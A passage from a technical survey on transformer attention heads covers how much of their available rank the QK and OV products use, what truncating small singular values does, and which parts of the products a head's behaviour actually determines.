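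Even with the rank limit, plain gradient descent on W would not reproduce factored training. It moves every component of W at the same rate, whereas balanced factors favour the directions they already use. For balanced factors and very small steps, the rule

dW/dt = −(W Wᵀ)^(1/2) G − G (Wᵀ W)^(1/2)

gives the same motion using only the product. It also keeps the rank from rising, because components between two directions with singular value zero do not move. A researcher could use this rule to study W_QK without its factors and still describe how gradient descent trains a head. It does not reproduce Adam, whose steps also depend on the coordinates of head space.

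## How much of the available rank trained heads use

The products of a GPT-2 head can have rank 64, and in a trained head all 64 singular values are normally above zero, but they are unequal. When interpretability researchers began reading GPT-2's OV products in 2022, they plotted the singular values for heads of GPT-2 medium, which has d_model = 1,024 and d_head = 64. A plot of the first 64 values showed a roughly exponential fall, steeper at the start, with the last value still about 0.6. The researchers took this as some evidence that the head uses most of its available space. An earlier plot had included the values beyond the 64th, which are zero apart from rounding errors. On a logarithmic scale, those values stretched the axis so far that the first 64 looked almost equal, and one reader mistakenly concluded that the matrix was close to a plain projection.

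A head whose singular values fall slowly may still use only part of its available rank. Removing the directions with small singular values might hardly change the model's predictions, and the tokens of a real text might have components along only a few of the directions that the weights provide. These properties have to be measured separately, and the measurements give very different answers.

### Five measures of effective rank

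Effective rank has several definitions. The table shows five measures for a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 22.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of nonzero singular values | 4 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ_1² | 22/16 = 1.375 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 484/274 ≈ 1.77 |
| 90% rank | Fewest singular values whose squares make up 90% of Σσ² | 2 |
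| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ p log p), where p = σ / Σσ | 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36 |

For the entropy rank, the shares p are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, every measure gives k, except the 90% rank, which gives about 0.9k. When the nonzero singular values are unequal, the measures can differ a lot. Suppose that 64 singular values fall by a constant ratio and the first is 16 times the last, roughly as in the corrected GPT-2 plot. The stable rank is then 11.8, the participation ratio 22.6, the 90% rank 26 and the entropy rank 48.5.

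Most of the gap comes from squaring. The stable rank, participation ratio and 90% rank use squared singular values, which give small ones little weight, whereas the entropy rank uses the singular values themselves. Applying the entropy formula to the squares of 4, 2, 1 and 1 gives 2.28 instead of 3.36. The pseudo-rank that Kobayashi and colleagues used in their weight decay experiments also uses unsquared values. Two researchers could therefore measure the same weights and report that heads use 75% of their dimensions in one case and 20% in the other.

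Studies also differ in what they measure. Some measure the product of a head's weight matrices, others a whole layer's query matrix, and others the vectors a model computes on text.

### What random weights already give

Training starts from random factors whose product already has unequal singular values. If the entries of a 64 × 768 matrix are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, its singular values lie roughly between √768 − √64 = 19.7 and √768 + √64 = 35.7. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution inside this range. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used this law as a reference and treated singular values outside the range as signs of learning.

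The law describes one random matrix, but a head's product contains two. The squared singular values of W_QK are the eigenvalues of W_Q W_Qᵀ W_K W_Kᵀ. In a random head, W_Q W_Qᵀ and W_K W_Kᵀ are each close to 768 times the identity, but not exactly, and their deviations add up. Let c = d_head / d_model, and scale the eigenvalues so that their average is 1. For large matrices, the average of the squared eigenvalues is 1 + c for one factor and 1 + 2c for the product. The participation ratio of a random product is therefore

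d_head / (1 + 2c)

At initialization, a GPT-2 small head has a participation ratio of 64 / (1 + 1/6) ≈ 54.9. Its largest singular value is about 2.3 times its smallest, its stable rank is about 32, and its 90% rank is about 52. A head with d_head = 128 in a model with d_model = 4,096 starts with a flatter spectrum, with a participation ratio of about 120.

A trained head's spectrum is evidence of learned structure only where it differs from the spectrum of a random head. A random head's effective rank is already below d_head, so comparing a trained head with a flat spectrum exaggerates the effect of training.

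### Trained QK products

In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) computed the singular values of W_QK for every head in five language models. The table shows the median 90% rank in each model. The random-factors column gives the large-matrix calculation for a head of the same size. The last column gives the 90% rank of the head's scores on real text, discussed at the end of this section.

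| Model | d_head | Trained W_QK | Random factors | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 49 | 52 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 38 | 55 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 75 | 108 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 128 | 70 | 105 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 66 | 109 | 10 |

The median head in GPT-2 small has a spectrum almost as flat as a random head's, which fits Lee's description of the weights' spectrum as flat in every model. The description fits the other four models less well, because their trained products need only 60% to 70% as many directions as random factors would. In a typical Mistral 7B head, the largest singular value accounts for about 4% of the squared weight, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 25, compared with about 81 for random factors.

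O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, reached a similar result using the participation ratio of the QK product. Over 9,512 heads in 14 models, the median ratio was 48.5, and fewer than 1% of heads had a ratio below 2. Just over half of these heads have d_head = 128, so random weights would give a median of about 120. The typical trained head thus has an effective rank much lower than a random head's but far above 1.

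For models with RoPE, both surveys describe only the scores at distance 0. Neither reports results by layer or head function, so they cannot show whether, for instance, induction heads have steeper spectra than previous-token heads.

These results seem to conflict with a common view, which Boncoraglio and colleagues summarize, that the attention matrices of pretrained transformers are approximately low-rank. Part of the disagreement is over what "low-rank" means, since a spectrum can fall much faster than a random one and still need half of the available directions to reach 90% of the squared weight. The summary also cites LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights, as evidence. But LoRA shows that a low-rank change to the weights can be enough, not that the weights themselves have low rank.

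### Trained OV products

There is less evidence on OV products. The 2022 plots covered heads of GPT-2 medium, and the researchers reported that the spectra looked very similar from head to head. The singular values fall approximately exponentially, clearly more steeply than in the random baseline, where the largest is only about twice the smallest. Kobayashi and colleagues' weight decay experiments also measured OV products, but there seems to be no survey comparable to those of Lee and O'Desky, and no breakdown by layer or type of head.

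### Layers, training time and width

Studies that follow weights through training or compare layers have mostly used the matrices that store all of a layer's heads together. The singular values of these matrices, like those of any single factor, depend on the coordinates of head space, so a layer's spectrum mixes the sizes of its heads with the shape of each head's spectrum. Trained factors are nearly balanced, which limits this effect.

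Training seems to make the spectra less even, though slowly. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the four attention matrices in a 12-layer language model over 30,000 training steps. The number of singular values needed to account for 99% of the squared weight started at about 590, close to the roughly 592 needed for a random 768 × 768 matrix. It fell to between 550 and 575 in every layer, a drop of only 3% to 7%.

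The change is easier to see among the largest singular values. Staats and colleagues compared checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. By the end of training, the value matrix in a late layer (block 20) had developed many singular values above the random range, while the output matrix stayed much closer to the random distribution. An early layer (block 2) had fewer and smaller outliers. In BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrices departed further from randomness than the output matrices did, which Staats and colleagues interpret as stronger learning in the queries. The singular vectors of the outliers support this interpretation, because they often lined up with directions in which the layer's inputs varied most.

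The data also affect rank. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) compared T5 language models with Chronos models, which forecast time series. As the models became wider, the numerical rank of the query matrix (the number of singular values above a small threshold) grew almost in proportion to the width in T5 but stayed low in Chronos. Chronos models trained with higher-rank vocabulary embeddings, from rank 1 to 32, also had higher numerical ranks. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of finished models because it deliberately changed the inputs. The rich vocabulary of text may be one reason language models use so many directions.

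### Cutting small singular values from the QK product

A direction with a small singular value might be noise or might be essential. The direct test is to remove it and measure the damage. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, did this for the QK product without retraining the models. For each pair of singular directions, they calculated an importance score

I_k = σ_k √(a_k b_k)

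where a_k and b_k measure how much the tokens of sample inputs vary along the query-side direction u_k and the key-side direction v_k. They kept the smallest set of directions whose scores add up to a share 1 − ε of the total.

They included the variation because a direction with a large singular value can still have no effect on the attention weights. If v_k · x_j is the same for every token j, the direction adds the same amount to every score in the row, which doesn't change the softmax output.

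With ε = 0.3, this method kept an average of 29 of 64 directions per head in the last four of the 12 layers of RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The F1 score on SQuAD 2.0, a test that asks questions about a passage, fell only from 83.01 to 82.85. The same cut in other layers lowered the score much more, as the table shows. Each score is for a model with only the listed layers cut.

| Model and task | Uncut | Layers cut and resulting score |
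|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, questions about a passage, ε = 0.3 | 83.0 | 0–3: 77.1; 4–7: 52.2; 8–11: 82.9 |
| ViT-B, image classification, ε = 0.1 | 81.1 | 0–2: 77.2; 3–5: 77.9; 6–8: 77.9; 9–11: 71.6 |
| Swin-B, image classification, ε = 0.1 | 84.7 | 0–3: 84.7; 12–15: 84.2; 20–23: 80.9 |
| DPT-Large, labelling image regions, ε = 0.1 | 46.0 | 0–3: 44.3; 8–11: 45.7; 16–19: 46.0 |

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the unused rank is in the early to middle layers for classification and in the late layers for tasks that need detail about individual tokens or image regions. The drops in performance follow this pattern, but the cuts did not remove the same amount of computation from each group of layers. In ViT-B, cutting layers 0–2 saved three times as much computation as cutting layers 6–8 and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, so layers 0–2 could just as well count as the more redundant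 ones.

Ranking directions by singular value alone worked worse than ranking them by the importance score, especially in RoBERTa. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, cutting directions in layers 4–7 by singular value gave an F1 score of 20.7, compared with 59.8 when cutting by importance score and 70.8 for the uncut model. The singular value ranking did worse even though it kept about ten more directions per head. Effective rank computed from the weights alone can therefore be a very poor guide to which directions a head needs.

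The importance score can be zero for a direction that affects attention. If every query has the same component along u_k but the keys vary along v_k, the direction raises the scores of certain tokens whatever the query is, as in a head that always attends to punctuation. But a_k is zero, so the direction's importance is also zero. Removing such directions may cause some of the damage.

The results for Llama 2 7B need more caution because the model uses RoPE. With ε = 0.1, cutting the rank of layers 8–11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, and cutting the rank of layers 4–7 raised it to 8.11. Sanyal and colleagues write the replacement factors in SVD coordinates and then apply the usual rotations. With RoPE, that change of coordinates alters the scores even if no direction is removed. The increases in perplexity may therefore come from both the removed directions and the change of coordinates,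 and the method cannot separate the two.

### Cutting whole-layer matrices

Staats and colleagues removed singular values from the whole-layer matrices of Pythia, one tenth at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. For the query, key and value matrices, the smaller singular values also mattered, and their effect declined gradually down the spectrum. For the output matrices, only a few singular values had a significant effect on perplexity.

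They also tested whether small singular values matter more after fine-tuning, using BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the normal variation between runs, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are safe to remove. The experiment removed singular values from every weight matrix except the embeddings, so it does not show how much of the effect came from attention. A direction of a whole-layer matrix can also span several heads, so removing a tenth of a layer's directions is different from removing a tenth of each head's.

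*Beyond Components* (2025) learns a mask over the singular directions of each head's QK and OV products. Training penalizes each direction the mask keeps, while keeping the masked model's predictions on one task close to the original model's. The number of directions kept reflects only that task, so it can be much smaller than the number the head needs across all text.

### Directions used on real text

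The scores that a head computes for a text of n tokens form an n × n matrix xᵀ W_QK x, which can have a much lower effective rank than W_QK if the residual vectors vary in only a few directions. Lee measured this on 256-token passages from five books, after subtracting each row's average because it doesn't affect the softmax. In a typical GPT-2 head, two components held 90% of the squared scores, although the weights needed 49. The scores needed 10 or 11 components in the three models with d_head = 128, slightly more than the 8 in Llama 3.2 1B, which has d_head = 64.

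The extreme result for GPT-2 may be partly a trivial effect of the query bias, which adds b_Qᵀ W_K x_j to every score for token j, regardless of the query. This part of the score matrix has rank 1, remains after subtracting row averages, and is missing from W_QK. If all queries gave high scores to the same tokens, that would also appear as a single large component.

A few components are not quite enough to reproduce the attention pattern. Lee cut the score matrices to 10 components and applied the softmax. In the median case, this moved 16% to 23% of each token's attention weight to other tokens. With 20 components, it moved 9% to 15%, and with 40 components, 3% to 7%. The softmax magnifies errors in large scores, so components that account for little of the sum of squared scores can still matter.

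Lee concludes that a head needs all its directions to handle different contexts, and that a fixed projection cannot compress its keys because the few directions in use change with each text. The number of components was stable across the five books, but Lee did not compare the directions themselves between texts. If two passages used the same ten directions, a fixed projection would work for both. Sanyal and colleagues' results for RoBERTa suggest that this is sometimes possible, since one fixed set of about 29 directions was enough for a whole test set in the late layers.

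Heads in the same layer can differ widely in the effective rank of their attention patterns. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured the patterns of all 144 heads in GPT-2 on 12 documents of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, the highest stable rank of any head was 4.2 times the lowest, and a second measure of effective rank gave a ratio of 6.6. A median over all heads hides this spread. These ranks don't show how many directions of W_QK each head used, because they were measured after the softmax, and the rank of the pattern can exceed the rank of the scores.

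Queries, keys and values themselves also vary in few directions, at least by stable rank, the strictest measure. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a low stable rank for all three in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, slightly lower for queries and keys than for values. Stable rank is sensitive to a single strong direction, so if all the keys share one large component, their stable rank is close to 1 however much they vary otherwise. Subtracting the average vector first avoids this problem.

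Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, subtracted the average before measuring what attention layers write to the residual stream. They collected 10 million vectors at each measurement point, mainly in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The entropy rank of the attention output was about 60% of d_model, compared with about 90% for the residual stream and the MLP output. They found similar gaps in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Keeping only the strongest 39.1% of the directions recovered over 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the attention output entirely. The corresponding figure for the MLP output was 95.3%.

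This is the best available evidence on the output side, but it covers whole layers, not individual heads. The layer has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each, enough to fill all 4,096 dimensions if every head wrote to its own subspace. An entropy rank of 60% could mean that each head uses only part of its 128 dimensions, or that each uses nearly all of them but the heads' subspaces overlap. Wang and colleagues favour overlap. They traced the weakest directions mainly to the output matrix, which shrinks parts of the heads' combined results. Measuring the effective rank of each head's output on the same tokens would distinguish the two cases.

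## Whether a head's behaviour fixes its two products

The norm and spectrum of a product describe a head only if the head's behaviour determines the product. By the formula for a head, the products determine the behaviour, but the reverse needs a proof. In 2024, Tran and colleagues proved that two layers with the same output for every input have the same products, apart from the order of their heads. They took this to suggest that the products characterize an attention layer in practice.

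The theorem assumes that residual vectors can take any value. This is false in a trained model, because layer normalization and the input text limit which vectors reach a head. A trained model may also come close to violating the theorem's other two conditions, full rank and distinct QK products. When the conditions fail, a head's two products can change without changing the model's behaviour.

### A constant added to every score

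Adding the same number t to all the scores of one query multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^t, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. So adding a matrix Δ to W_QK leaves the attention pattern unchanged if, for each query token i, x_iᵀ Δ x_j is the same for every key token j.

If residual vectors could take any value, only Δ = 0 would qualify, because x_j = 0 gives a score change of 0 and every other key would have to match it. But suppose all the vectors satisfy n · x = c, for a fixed vector n and a fixed number c. Then for any vector a, the change Δ = a nᵀ adds

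x_iᵀ a nᵀ x_j = c (a · x_i)

to each score, which depends only on the query.

The token-to-token matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E has this freedom. It represents each token by a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the entries of such a list always add up to 1. Adding a constant to any row therefore leaves the attention unchanged. With a vocabulary of two tokens, adding 10 to the first row gives:

| | Original | Shifted |
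|---|---|---|
| Rows | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (11, 9), (−1, 1) |
| Attention from token 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Attention from token 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 14.3 |
| Singular values | 2, 0 | 14.2, 1.4 |

The shift raises the rank from 1 to 2. The key direction with the largest singular value now has components 0.77 and 0.63, so it hardly distinguishes the two tokens. The head behaves identically, but the cosine similarity between the original and shifted matrices, treated as lists of entries, is only 0.14.

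Comparisons down a column also fail. In the original matrix, the entry for token 2 attending to itself (1) is larger than the entry for token 1 attending to token 2 (−1), but after the shift the first is still 1 and the second is 9. Elhage and colleagues met this problem when they fixed a source token and listed the destination tokens with the largest QK entries. They noted that QK weights are not comparable between queries and that there is no clear right way to normalize them.

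The usual remedy is to subtract each row's average, which turns the shifted matrix back into the original. With thin factors, this only means subtracting the average key from every key, so it takes little computation and cannot raise the rank. The result depends on which tokens go into the average. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, centred the scores of 16 language models on real texts in two ways, averaging over all tokens in a passage or only over those the query can attend to. Both give the same attention, but the singular values of the centred scores can differ.

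Centring removes only what all keys share. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, Lee found an average centred score of about 6.1 for the first token of the passage and about 1.5 for a token with itself. The preference for the first token is real because it changes where the attention goes.

The key bias in GPT-2 has no effect for the same reason. It adds q_i · b_K to every score in row i, as *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) and Morrow point out. However, the standard form in TransformerLens comes from the SVD of a 769 × 769 product that includes b_K, so its singular values depend on b_K even though b_K has no effect. Setting b_K to zero first avoids this. With RoPE the key bias does matter, because the rotation turns it by a different angle at each position.

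The final softmax creates the same freedom on the output side. Each column of W_U W_OV W_E lists how attending to one token changes the score of every possible next token. Suppose the column for token 2 is (5, 3). Token 2 raises its own score by 3, which looks like copying, but its probability falls because the score of token 1 rises by 5. Subtracting the column's average gives (1, −1), which shows the true effect. By default, TransformerLens does this by subtracting the mean from the unembedding.

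### What layer normalization removes

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) describes layer normalization, before its learned scale and shift, as a projection onto a sphere perpendicular to the all-ones vector **1**. After this step in GPT-2 small, a vector's 768 coordinates add up to 0 and its length is √768, about 27.7.

Once the learned scale and shift are folded into the neighbouring weights, every vector x that a head reads satisfies **1** · x = 0. For any vector u in head space,

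(W_K + u **1**ᵀ) x = W_K x

and the same holds for W_Q and W_V. On the output side, every later layer and the final unembedding subtract the mean again, so adding any multiple of **1** to a column of W_O also has no effect. Each of the four factors therefore has 64 free numbers of this kind, or 256 per head.

In the running QK example, removing this direction means subtracting each row's average from that row, then each column's average from that column. The score of two vectors stays the same if each vector's coordinates add up to 0. For example, the query vector (1, −1, 0) and the key vector (0, 1, −1) score 3 both before and after the subtraction.

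| | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 7.55 | 2.67 |
| Singular values | 7.23, 2.17 | 2.19, 1.52 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 1.48 |

About 88% of the original matrix's squared norm was in a direction that no input can reach. The matrix looked dominated by one pair of directions, but the part that inputs can reach uses two pairs almost equally.

Composition scores can suffer even more. If a later head's W_K contains u **1**ᵀ and an earlier head's W_O contains **1** sᵀ, their product contains

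(u **1**ᵀ)(**1** sᵀ) = 768 u sᵀ

so two heads can appear strongly connected through a channel that layer normalization closes. This helps to explain why Yamagiwa and colleagues found that preprocessing changes composition scores substantially.

The default preprocessing in TransformerLens removes these components by centring the weights. In models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, this would change the output, because RMSNorm rescales a vector without subtracting its mean. According to the library's documentation, centring should be switched off for these models.

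Tran and colleagues' 2026 method for matching heads centres each row of W_QK over the residual coordinates to account for the softmax shift. The term this removes is the same for every key only if all residual vectors have the same coordinate sum. That is true directly after the mean subtraction in layer normalization, but not for arbitrary vectors or after RMSNorm.

Normalization also makes the overall scale of the residual stream arbitrary. Doubling every weight and bias that writes to the stream leaves the normalized vectors unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The norm of W_OV is therefore meaningful only relative to the other matrices that write to the stream, and comparing it between two models requires a common scale. The scale of W_QK is not arbitrary, because doubling it makes the attention more concentrated.

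Folding does not remove the division by the standard deviation, which varies from token to token. Suppose a head's keys read only the first two coordinates of a residual vector (1, −1, 0, 0). If an earlier layer adds (0, 0, 5, −5), nothing changes for this head judging by the products alone, but the vector's length grows from √2 to √52 and the key becomes 5.1 times shorter. To test the effect of such interference in models trained to add numbers, Menary and colleagues changed vector lengths by up to 10%, and attention shifted to a different token in about 1% of cases. The products describe how a head responds to normalized vectors, so they only approximate its response to what earlier layers write.

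### Directions that the inputs never use

If no residual vector has a component along some direction, the head's behaviour does not determine how the products act on that direction. In the running example, only the block of W_QK with rows (1, 2) and (3, 0) affects the scores if the third residual coordinate is always 0, and the other five entries are arbitrary. If the vectors reaching a GPT-2 small head spanned only 600 of the 768 dimensions, each of W_Q, W_K and W_V would have 64 × 168 = 10,752 free parameters, more than M and N have together.

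A real residual stream probably has few exactly empty directions, but it can have many nearly empty ones. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large d_model, token embeddings are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Later layers can fill the rest, so the freedom should be greatest for heads in the first layer.

Plain gradient descent leaves the weights of W_K in an empty direction at their random starting values, because the gradient is built from the residual vectors of the key tokens. Weight decay shrinks these weights, halving them about every 23,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. Adam can also change them, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can produce updates in directions where the gradient is zero. Part of the fall in rank that Kobayashi and colleagues saw under stronger weight decay could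 come from shrinking weights in unused directions rather than from simplifying what the heads do.

The remedy is to measure the products only on the directions in use. A researcher can project them onto the main directions of the residual vectors from a sample of text, or weight each direction by how much it is used. If S is the average of x xᵀ over query tokens and C is the covariance of the key tokens, then

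‖S^(1/2) W_QK C^(1/2)‖²

is the average squared score after subtracting each query's average, treating queries and keys as independent. The two sides need different matrices because the softmax ignores a component shared by all keys, whereas a component shared by all queries can steer every query towards the same tokens. Singular values of the plain W_QK can be badly wrong by comparison, as Sanyal and colleagues found when they ranked directions without regard to how the tokens vary. The price is that the result depends on the sample. A direction that is empty in encyclopedia articles may be in use in computer code.

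A head's output on a single text does not even determine its attention pattern. Suppose a head with d_head = 1 has values 2, 1 and 1.5 for three tokens. It outputs 1.5 if it attends equally to the first two tokens, and also if it attends only to the third. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that this ambiguity exists when there are more tokens than the rank of the matrix of value vectors. For GPT-2 small and a text of 1,024 tokens, at least 1,024 − 64 − 1 = 959 dimensions of the last token's attention weights are free. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tran and colleagues, because a single W_QK has to produce suitable weights for every text.

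### Reordering and splitting heads

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary, and the heads of two models must be matched before the models can be compared. In 2026, Tran and colleagues tested how well the products identify matching heads, using six-layer models with four heads per layer that differed only in a retrained first attention layer. Comparing products gave a good ordering of the heads, though not always the best one. When all 24 possible orderings were ranked by loss barrier, its average rank was between 2.2 and 4.7, where lower is better.

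Splitting a head changes the products themselves. Theus and colleagues point out that a head gives the same output as two heads that share its QK product and have OV products α W_OV and (1 − α) W_OV, for any number α. More generally, any two OV products that add up to W_OV work, as long as each has rank at most d_head. The table splits the OV product from the two-token example with d_head = 1.

| | Rows of the OV product | Frobenius norm | Nonzero eigenvalue |
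|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | (0, 0), (3, 3) | 4.24 | 3 |
| One half of the split | (0, 0), (3, 10) | 10.44 | 10 |
| Other half | (0, 0), (0, −7) | 7 | −7 |

The eigenvalues suggest that one of the new heads copies what it attends to and the other suppresses it. Together they do exactly what the original head did. The norms, copying scores and composition scores of each new head depend on how the original was split.

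Trained heads are unlikely to have exactly the same QK product, but two heads give the same attention pattern on every text if their QK products differ only by a softmax shift, or only in directions that the inputs never use. If the patterns are merely similar, moving a large matrix from one head's OV product to the other's changes the output only slightly. Elhage and colleagues mention a related problem, in which a head has a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair.

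The remedy is to compare attention patterns on text, group the heads whose patterns match, and interpret the sum of each group's OV products. This requires a threshold for what counts as a match, and two heads may match on some texts but not others. In the extreme case where a head's OV product is zero, its QK product can be anything without changing the head's output.

### What this means for the products-only view

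The freedoms from the softmax and layer normalization are few compared with the 8,192 dimensions of M and N, and subtracting averages removes them exactly. Skipping that step can still ruin a measurement, because a free component can be at least as large as the rest of the matrix. Unused directions and similar heads are more serious problems because handling them requires a sample of text and a choice of cutoff, so the cleaned-up product depends on the text as well as the head.

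What behaviour does fix is narrower than the products. For one query and two keys that actually occur, it fixes the difference

x_iᵀ W_QK (x_j − x_l)

provided that the attention pattern is known. It also fixes the combined contribution of all heads that share a pattern. A large singular value of W_QK is evidence about a head only if it shows up in such differences. The products remain far better objects than the factors, whose entries can change completely even when every one of these quantities stays the same, but they are not the final description of a head.

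These results also assume that someone can observe each layer's output. A whole model's predictions determine less about the products, because rotating the residual stream changes every product but not the predictions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes it as still an open problem whether the function of a deep attention network with softmax determines its weights, up to the known symmetries. This problem concerns simplified networks with no residual connections or layer normalization, and the existing result covers only single-head networks without the softmax.
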